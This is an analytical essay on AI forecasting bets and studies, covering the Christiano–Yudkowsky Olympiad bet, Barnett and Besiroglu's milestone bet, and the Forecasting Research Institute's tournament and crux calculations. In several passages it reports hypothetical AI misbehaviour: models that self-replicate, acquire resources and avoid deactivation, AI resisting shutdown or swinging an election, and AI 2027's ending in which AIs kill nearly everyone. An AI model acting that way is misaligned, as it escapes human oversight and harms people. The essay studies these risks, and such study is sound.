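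Christiano said a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. A gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on who decides to put in the engineering effort than on the steady growth of machine learning systems. It would also support Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict, because Christiano thought he understood the field well enough for his surprise to be meaningful.

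To move from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff after an AI won gold, he must have thought gold a little over twice as likely if takeoff was going to be hard, at about 13% compared with 6% otherwise. Four years without a gold medal should then have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 24%.

He also acknowledged the limits of the bet. The bet mainly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result would reveal little about whether extrapolating trends works. Few people had worked on theorem proving, so it would not test his belief that progress is continuous in crowded fields. Theorem proving also had little economic value, so the bet would not test his expectation of heavy investment in valuable AI before takeoff.

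These reasons fit awkwardly with a move from 30% to 50%. If the bet provides little evidence about continuity, trends or investment, it is odd that losing it would change his view of takeoff so much. Perhaps he would have taken the loss as a general sign that he was overconfident, but that would be a reason to trust all his forecasts less, and only indirectly a reason to expect a hard takeoff.

### Gold without problem 6

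In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. The systems took days, much longer than contestants get. Christiano had said in advance that a silver medal would not change his mind or earn Yudkowsky any credit, because he gave a bronze or silver perhaps a 20% chance, much higher than he gave gold.

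Other people had also been betting on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Its market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2022 one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, still far above both men's forecasts. The price had reached 85% by early 2025, but it was back down to 45% shortly before that year's contest.

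Before the contest, Christiano explained on the market's page how he would judge the result. He would accept formal proofs or ordinary written ones, but would give no partial credit. The developers had to finalize their system before seeing the problems, and they could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. They could grade the answers themselves, as long as their grading looked defensible.

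Even this bet turned out to be ambiguous. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which would allow an AI built after the July contest, but Christiano had meant an AI built before it. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. With Yudkowsky at 16%, a success would then have favored Yudkowsky's view by about 0.7 bits instead of one.

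The ambiguity did not affect the outcome. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's. The market resolved to yes later that year, and Christiano confirmed the result.

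Neither model solved problem 6. It was a combinatorics problem, so it counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. The event he had given less than a 4% chance therefore did not happen. This does not count in his favor against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for it.

But the unsolved problem does matter for the updates he had announced. He had said that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less. That condition was met, so by his own rule he should have ended up between 30% and 50% on hard takeoff, but he never said where.

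General-purpose language models won gold in a year when it required 35 points, whereas he had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would win in a year when 28 or fewer were enough. He was right that hard combinatorics problems would be the last to be solved. The silver medallist's 2015 example was even closer to the actual result, with 35 points and a combinatorics problem left unsolved at the end, although that commenter was imagining specialised software.

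The result may also fit Christiano's general view of technology better than the bet suggests. Large companies achieved it by spending heavily on general methods, and two of them did so within days of each other. In 2021 Christiano had said he would be surprised by a big result from an uncrowded field, but by 2025 AI mathematics had become crowded. One commenter wrote after the contest that they had lost track of which models of the world had led to the disagreement.

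### How far to move

When he published the bet, Christiano also suggested that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if there was a gold medal, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there wasn't. A commenter thought these factors were far too large, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question, and found about 1.05 and 1.005 more reasonable.

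Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. His numbers described what would happen if each man bet his credibility on the forecast like money. But he said it would be reasonable not to update very much, because the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and people really want to know whose model of AI is right.

I think the commenter was right. A factor of 1.05 is about 0.07 bits, so it would take fourteen such results to double the odds. One bit is a fair score for the two forecasts, 8% and 16%, but we don't know how closely either followed from a view of takeoff. If careful thought would have led Christiano to 12% and Yudkowsky to 13%, their long-run views barely differed on the question, and most of the gap between their forecasts came from how they guessed.

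Christiano's later account supports this reading. In his comment before the 2025 contest, he recalled first saying that gold was "significantly more than 5 years away" and dismissing 2025 as totally out of reach. He raised his estimate sharply within the same week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Because he had seen no new AI progress in that time, he concluded that he had misjudged the difficulty of tasks in a subject he knew, more than the future of AI. He had overestimated that difficulty, and Yudkowsky had naturally picked the claim he most disagreed with.

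He thought this bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final number too low. But he said the bigger factor was that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is about what an 8% forecast implies, since he had expected gold only if progress was unusually fast. Neither man appears to have published a revised estimate of takeoff since the contest.

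Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) separately argues that the 2025 contest was uninformative, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. A typical Olympiad has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 Chen gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the models solved, and 50 to problem 6. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated as high as 50.

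AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. A DeepMind system had solved one rated 40 for difficulty at the 2024 Olympiad, and in May 2025 Google announced that a language model had solved one rated 30 from the American national contest. So the gold medals showed only that AI's ability lay somewhere between medium and extremely hard problems. A hard but less extreme problem would have been a more useful test, because it was uncertain whether the models would solve it.

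Epoch AI did think the models had become more reliable. With one attempt at each problem, the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no program could check for them. But they hadn't needed much insight. The first problem, for instance, becomes easy once a person notices that one of the lines must cover a side of a triangle. The models lacked that spatial intuition and used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same point.

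This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but it doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's bit. The bet compares forecasts made in 2021, when the best systems were much weaker. If models could nearly win gold by the spring of 2025, most of the evidence came before the contest. The unusually easy problems don't help Christiano either, because he had allowed for an easy year when he settled on 8%. AI's results in 2026 also soon settled the question of whether it could do harder mathematics.

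At least two people were closer to right than Yudkowsky. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, which would earn nearly one bit more than Yudkowsky's 16% on a logarithmic score. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another forecaster's bet at even odds in early 2023, which makes sense only for someone who thought gold more likely than not. That forecaster had seen a year more of progress than the commenter. Someone could evidently expect a gold medal without sharing Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

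### Seven milestones

Two months after Christiano published the Olympiad bet, a forum post claimed a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Its author wanted the leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim was strongly overstated, and in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022) they offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

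They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a set deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and three to one in their own favour for a deadline of 1 January 2030. Two people took the bets. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the earlier deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later one.

Barnett later went through the list and found that he had been careless about nearly all of it:

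| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | The trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
| A training run costing $1 billion or using 10^30 operations | The existing trend would easily reach this in another three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
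| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test's checks |
| Gold at the Olympiad, by Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably handles the dishes at close to human speed | Still probably right to bet against it |
| Tesla cars that make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most human drivers cover that distance, so it was a lower bar than it seemed |

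The first shock came within months of the offer, when a model scored much higher on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the dataset for the first time and saw how simple many of the problems were. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. In November 2022 he wrote that he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, before the terms strictly required it, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

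On a related market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a commenter from the losing side attributed the loss to expecting advanced AI too late and to not noticing that they would lose if existing trends merely continued. The second reason matters more here, because a bet on whether trends will slow down is a poor way to separate people who expect them to continue for five years from people who expect them to continue for twenty.

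The odds didn't separate people very well either. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2029 might reasonably refuse to bet on two of the milestones at even odds, and would need to be more than 75% sure of them to take the 2030 bet. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should find them much more likely. But not everyone thought the milestones had to come first. One commenter pointed out that an AI might take over every country on Earth without being able to wash dishes. The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, expected only two of the seven milestones, MMLU and APPS, and possibly the mathematics one.

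Barnett chose benchmarks partly because they didn't favor either view of takeoff. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff would expect high scores before AGI, even if AI had almost no economic effect until then. This made the bet acceptable to more people, but neither result could provide much evidence about takeoff.

After the concession, one commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the short timeline he had bet against. Barnett declined. His median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant an AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant one that radically transforms the human condition. He still saw a large gap between doing well on tests and transforming the world, because regulation or war could cause long delays. Losing the bet changed his long-run forecast a great deal, but he and his critics still disagreed about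 the size of that gap, and none of the bet's milestones measured it.

Some critics objected that money is worth little to someone who expects the world to end. The economist Bryan Caplan had avoided this problem in a bet with Yudkowsky by paying him upfront. Yudkowsky has to pay Caplan if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Another public wager, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, runs until the end of 2027. Such bets show that people mean what they say, but they are less useful as tests because only the end of the world could settle them before the deadline.

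### Predictions without numbers

In May 2022, a widely read forum post warned people against boasting about forecasting track records they don't have. People disagreed about whether someone who has made many confident predictions, but few with probabilities attached, can claim to have been proved right.

The Olympiad bet shows why exact probabilities matter. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and asked him to state a higher probability in advance if he did. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold medal but lost about 0.44 bits without one, more than three times his loss at 16%. Saying "at least 16%" let him sound more confident than 16% without risking the larger loss, so Christiano held him to 16%.

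Giving a probability can also protect a forecaster who turns out to be wrong. If Christiano had said only that gold was significantly more than five years away, people could now quote that as a failed prediction. Because he went on to say 8%, we can see that he lost one bit.

It is also easy to misjudge what a rival's view predicts. In a comment on Christiano's post, Yudkowsky again cited very highly paid programmers and a $10 trillion training run as signs of Christiano's world. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million a year, and that he expected such a training run only after people had faced the risks of misaligned AI. Without this reply, if neither had happened by 2040, Yudkowsky might have counted that against a view Christiano didn't hold.

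Predictions without a number are still worth considering, because they can favour one side even if nobody can say by how much. Scored bets can also mislead. Barnett and Besiroglu lost theirs largely because they hadn't looked closely at the tests they were betting on. Christiano wrote that worldviews don't usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined". If he is right, a fair record would need many more scored questions than the one he and Yudkowsky had after four years.

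## 2022 to 2025: forecasting studies measure how much near-term questions can settle

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement by talking, while Barnett and Besiroglu published the terms of a bet and waited for someone to accept them. Neither approach showed how useful the best available question could be. Starting in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran two studies that came closer to showing this. In the second, its researchers measured how much the answer to a near-term question would change someone's long-run forecast.

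### The tournament of 2022

FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who summarised the results with FRI, 169 people took part. Some were superforecasters, who had a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of events a few months or years ahead. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. FRI rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy, so each side had a reason to try to persuade the other.

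The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Experts were also more worried about the other dangers, but the gap was widest for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

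Superforecasters and experts often agreed about the next few years of AI, and when they differed, the gap could be modest. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Yudkowsky and Christiano had also struggled to find short-term predictions they disagreed on a year earlier, although they were arguing about takeoff and the tournament was about the size of the risk.

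Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation for the lack of persuasion. He thought many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months on a dozen subjects was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, a longer discussion between better-informed people should have brought the forecasts closer together.

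### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together to find out what would settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) described the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

They recruited 11 "skeptics", who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Many of them were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

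The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they also met in pairs, with one person from each side, to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change them. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

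By the end, the skeptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five forecasts rose and four fell, not counting one that changed because of a typing error. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

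Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of this. In a survey afterwards, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other side's own. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

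That argument may be the most important one. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained that skeptics tend to list the steps that must happen before humanity dies out, while concerned people tend to list the steps needed for humanity to survive. Each group multiplies the probabilities of its steps and gets a small number. The groups had different ideas about what happens by default, and it is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would show which is right.

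Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably change participants' minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of scholars said their collaboration had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Value of information

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger disagreement. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four. Nearly all of these questions would have an answer by 2030. For each, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was.

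To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. A question has a high VOI only if its answer is uncertain and could change the forecast substantially. For instance, skeptics would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they saw only about a 1 in 400 chance of this, so they expected the question to change their forecast by almost nothing.

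Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and let C be a yes to the near-term question. Then:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two forecasts. If p is the correct probability, D is how much a forecast of p will beat a forecast of q, on average, on a logarithmic score. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%.

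One of the best questions concerned ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment.

A concerned participant with the alias Yael gave this a 31.5% chance. A yes would raise Yael's forecast of catastrophe from 22.9% to 30.5%. A no would lower it to 19.4%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 22.9%. In base-10 logarithms, D is about 0.0066 for the rise and 0.0016 for the fall. The VOI is therefore 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032.

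That is about a hundredth of a bit. If an oracle told Yael whether the catastrophe would happen, the information would be worth 0.234 on the same scale, so the METR question is worth 1.35% as much. Rosenberg and colleagues report this percentage because the raw numbers make skeptics look harder to inform than they are. Even an oracle's answer would be worth only 0.0034 to someone who is already 99.9% sure of the outcome.

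A question can also have no value. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the study, includes a skeptic called Eve who gave a 15% chance to a set of destructive AI-assisted cyberattacks. Eve's forecast of catastrophe was 3% whether or not the attacks happened, so the question's VOI was zero.

### What would change their minds

The table shows the median answers to eight of the questions. The last two columns give the median VOI as a percentage of what an oracle would be worth.

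| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimate | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
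| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

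Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would persuade you too. But this is an unsatisfying crux, because we still don't know what that something would be.

Otherwise, the concerned group cared most about progress on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. They would lower their forecast to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a solution in principle. Such agreement would not change the median skeptic's forecast. Skeptics were more interested in lethal technology and in real examples of AI seeking power, such as an AI swinging an election on its own initiative.

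Near-term economic growth was a poor test of the rival views. Several participants pointed out that the US had grown at 4% in the late 1990s without advanced AI, and others saw no clear connection between growth and risk. The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic's forecast was below every concerned participant's. This question had the highest VOI of any for the concerned group, at 8.93%.

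But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would be a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. Growth figures might still help settle a dispute about takeoff, as Christiano had proposed, but these participants disagreed about what the figures would imply about danger.

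The table also shows that these groups, unlike Christiano and Yudkowsky, easily found near-term disagreements. If the US requires testing by 2030, the likelihood ratio will be 80/10, or three bits in favour of the concerned group's forecast. That is three times what Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad bet. Yet the median participant on each side said that learning whether the US had required testing wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe. The result would help an observer decide which group forecasts AI policy better, but the observer would still have to decide how much that matters for extinction.

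On some technical questions, the skeptics expected more from AI than the concerned group did. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems, compared with the concerned group's 10%, and were slightly more confident about AI coding. A person's forecast of AI's capabilities in 2030 was evidently a poor predictor of how dangerous they thought AI would be.

Rosenberg and colleagues also identified the best question for each individual. That question was worth 5.29% of an oracle for the median concerned participant and 9.53% for the median skeptic. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the highest of more than thirty rough estimates tends to be an overestimate.

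### Value of discrimination

Two people can both find a question informative and still end up as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much they expect the answer to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. If two people forecast a and b, their disagreement is S(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a). Then:

VOD = S now − [w × S after a yes + (1 − w) × S after a no]

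The weight w is a compromise between the two people's estimates of the chance of a yes. To find it, the researchers multiply the two people's odds, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability.

For the METR question, the median pair was Yael and a skeptic called Blake, who gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and would then forecast 0.22%, or 0.196% after a no. The calculation goes as follows:

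1. Their disagreement now is about 0.493.
2. After a yes it would be 0.696, because Yael would move up much further than Blake.
3. After a no it would be 0.401, because Yael would move down and Blake would hardly move.
4. The odds are 0.176 for Blake and 0.460 for Yael, so the compromise odds are 0.285, which makes w 22.17%.
5. Their expected disagreement afterwards is 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466.

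The VOD is about 0.026, or 5.35% of the original disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues applied that percentage to the 22.7-point gap between the two forecasts and concluded that the question would close about 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps directly in percentage points gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. By either calculation, one of the best questions they found would leave about 95% of the gap in place.

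This small expected reduction comes almost entirely from using a compromise probability for a yes, which is lower than Yael's and so treats Blake as partly right about the next few years. The expected gap would fall to about 20.9 points with Blake's 15%, but would stay at 22.7 with Yael's own 31.5%. Yael can't expect to become less worried on hearing the answer, because Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by Yael's own chance of a yes, already average 22.9%.

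The same reasoning explains why some questions should push people further apart. Riley, who was concerned, put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, put it at one in a billion whatever the researchers said. Claire also thought the researchers were very unlikely to halve their estimates, so the compromise puts most of the weight on the outcome that would raise Riley's estimate, and their disagreement should grow by about 10%.

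The METR question, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, produced the most expected convergence for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs. Most of the expected convergence would come from a no, which would mean several more years of progress without the dangerous capabilities. A yes would make the skeptics about ten times more worried, but they thought it very unlikely.

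Concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another, Zoe, would be slightly reassured that people were testing AI well enough to discover the problem. James, a skeptic, objected that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that the discovery would lead people to improve their safeguards.

### Why a better question is hard to find

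In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement in expectation. If one did, they would already disagree less, because their forecasts take into account what they expect to happen by 2030. Two people who agree about the next few years, and about what those years would imply, can't disagree much about 2100.

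Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an exception. Suppose Alice gives AI extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would put the risk at 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they would agree almost completely, so the growth question has 99.3% of the highest possible VOD.

A question works this well only when two people disagree sharply about the answer but agree about what it would mean. The 22 participants often disagreed about both. The median skeptic's forecast never rose above 1.3% after any answer, and the median concerned participant's never fell below 2%. Most of their disagreement was about what would follow from the events of the next few years.

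That doesn't rule out a large change by 2030. The 5% figure is for one question at a time, and nobody asked the participants how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Real events would also settle details that the participants may have imagined differently. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a skeptic may imagine one that meets the definition on a technicality, while a concerned participant may imagine one that defies a powerful government.

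### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a range of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, while the median skeptic gave 30%.

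They expected them at very different times. The concerned group gave 35% to the period before 2100, 3% to the following century and 1% to the rest of the thousand years. The skeptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.)

Both groups thought powerful AI, defined as AI that surpasses human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, was very likely to arrive this century. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said never.

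The skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks might need people for a long time, as has happened with driving. AI might take much longer to develop physical skills than intellectual ones, and it would need physical skills to take control of resources. Societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

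This helps explain why AI progress by 2030 was such a weak crux. The skeptics already expected very capable AI, so more evidence that it was coming would not have contradicted them. They doubted that capable AI would soon take control, and on their view the world would have seen very little of that process by 2030.

Many skeptics also thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

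### Can people predict their own reactions?

VOI and VOD both depend on people knowing how they would respond to events that haven't happened. Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence on whether people can do this, and some of their own results are discouraging.

Participants twice considered a scenario in which AI kills increasing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant forecast a 37% chance of existential catastrophe if this happened. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the forecast if it didn't happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned group's estimated chance of a yes on the METR question also fell, from 40% in the quick version to 25% in the longer one.

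With only 11 people in each group, chance could also have affected which questions ranked highest. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the same participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. For the skeptics, much of the ranking was noise, although the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws.

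*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises a more basic problem with the method, arguing that people who disagree often see the world differently. Each might divide the future into different events, so a shared list of questions could miss the ones that matter most in one person's thinking.

Following the same people for years would help show whether they react to events as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now regularly uses panels of experts and skilled forecasters, according to *About FRI*. One of them, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys the same people about AI, so it could record how their forecasts change as events happen.

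### Scoring the tournament

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the scores that September. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that FRI had hoped to learn whether short-term accuracy was associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

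Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on near-term questions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, although their median forecasts of human extinction caused by AI differed by a factor of eight. Comparing their accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's view of that risk.

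Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad gold medal came in 2025, five years earlier than the experts predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the experts had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. If a single event with those probabilities occurred, the experts would gain about 1.3 bits over the superforecasters. Several such questions would not be independent, so their gains could not simply be added.

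So the more worried group did better on AI. This is some evidence for their view, since a few skeptics had argued that dangerous AI was unlikely to arrive by 2100, and faster progress weakens that argument. But the skeptics of 2023, most of them superforecasters from the tournament, already thought there was a 90% chance of powerful AI this century. They gave catastrophe a low probability mainly because of what they thought would happen after powerful AI arrived, and none of the benchmarks tested that.

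Most of the 2023 questions will have answers by 2030. FRI has left open how much people should then trust the more accurate side's forecast for 2100.

### Asking language models for cruxes

It took 22 people eight weeks to find a question that might close 5% of the gap between rival views. Language models can produce and compare arguments much faster than people, and in 2026 researchers tested whether they could also find cruxes.

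Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast the same event many times. The researchers defined a crux as a factual question on which the forecasts differed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They used 15 events from Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts each, and 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each.

Researchers compared three ways of finding cruxes. The one that took the least effort was to ask a model in advance what its forecasts would disagree about. Another was to have a model pick out the cruxes from one finished forecast. The most thorough was to compare finished forecasts two at a time and record each factual question on which they differed. A program then grouped questions that meant the same thing.

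The cruxes that models named in advance matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle of the same questions would have. Before one basketball game, for example, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts actually differed on how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. Looking for cruxes in a single forecast worked better but still missed many.

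Most of the models that wrote the forecasts were small, so stronger ones might do better. For the Metaculus events, the model naming cruxes in advance also hadn't seen the search results that the forecasts relied on. But the missing search results can't fully explain the outcome, because in the basketball test the model had read the same reports as the forecasters.

CruxBench, by Dai and colleagues, tests whether the cruxes that models name matter to bettors. It scores a crux by how far a prediction market moves when the answer becomes known. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the time of the answer at random.

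The participants in the 2023 study also had to name their cruxes in advance. People may be better at this than small language models, but nobody has shown that they are. Researchers could check by comparing the participants' written reasons in pairs, as Reber and colleagues did with forecasts, to see which factual questions they actually disagreed on. This would also avoid a fixed list of questions that some participants might never have thought to ask.

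## 2025: two opposed camps look for near-term disagreements and find few

Most people in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. In 2025, two small teams looked for short-term predictions that would separate their views, in a disagreement that should be resolved sooner. One team expected AI to transform the world within about ten years, while the other expected its effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. Each had published a long account of its view that April, coincidentally two weeks apart, and the two texts reached far more readers than either team had expected.

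### Two accounts of the coming years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional AI company from the middle of 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, Eli Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI. Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

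The plot depends on AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI. Early in 2026, the company improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. By January 2027, its newest model can triple the normal pace. Over that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The story has two endings. In the one its writers thought more likely, AIs with their own goals kill nearly everyone in 2030.

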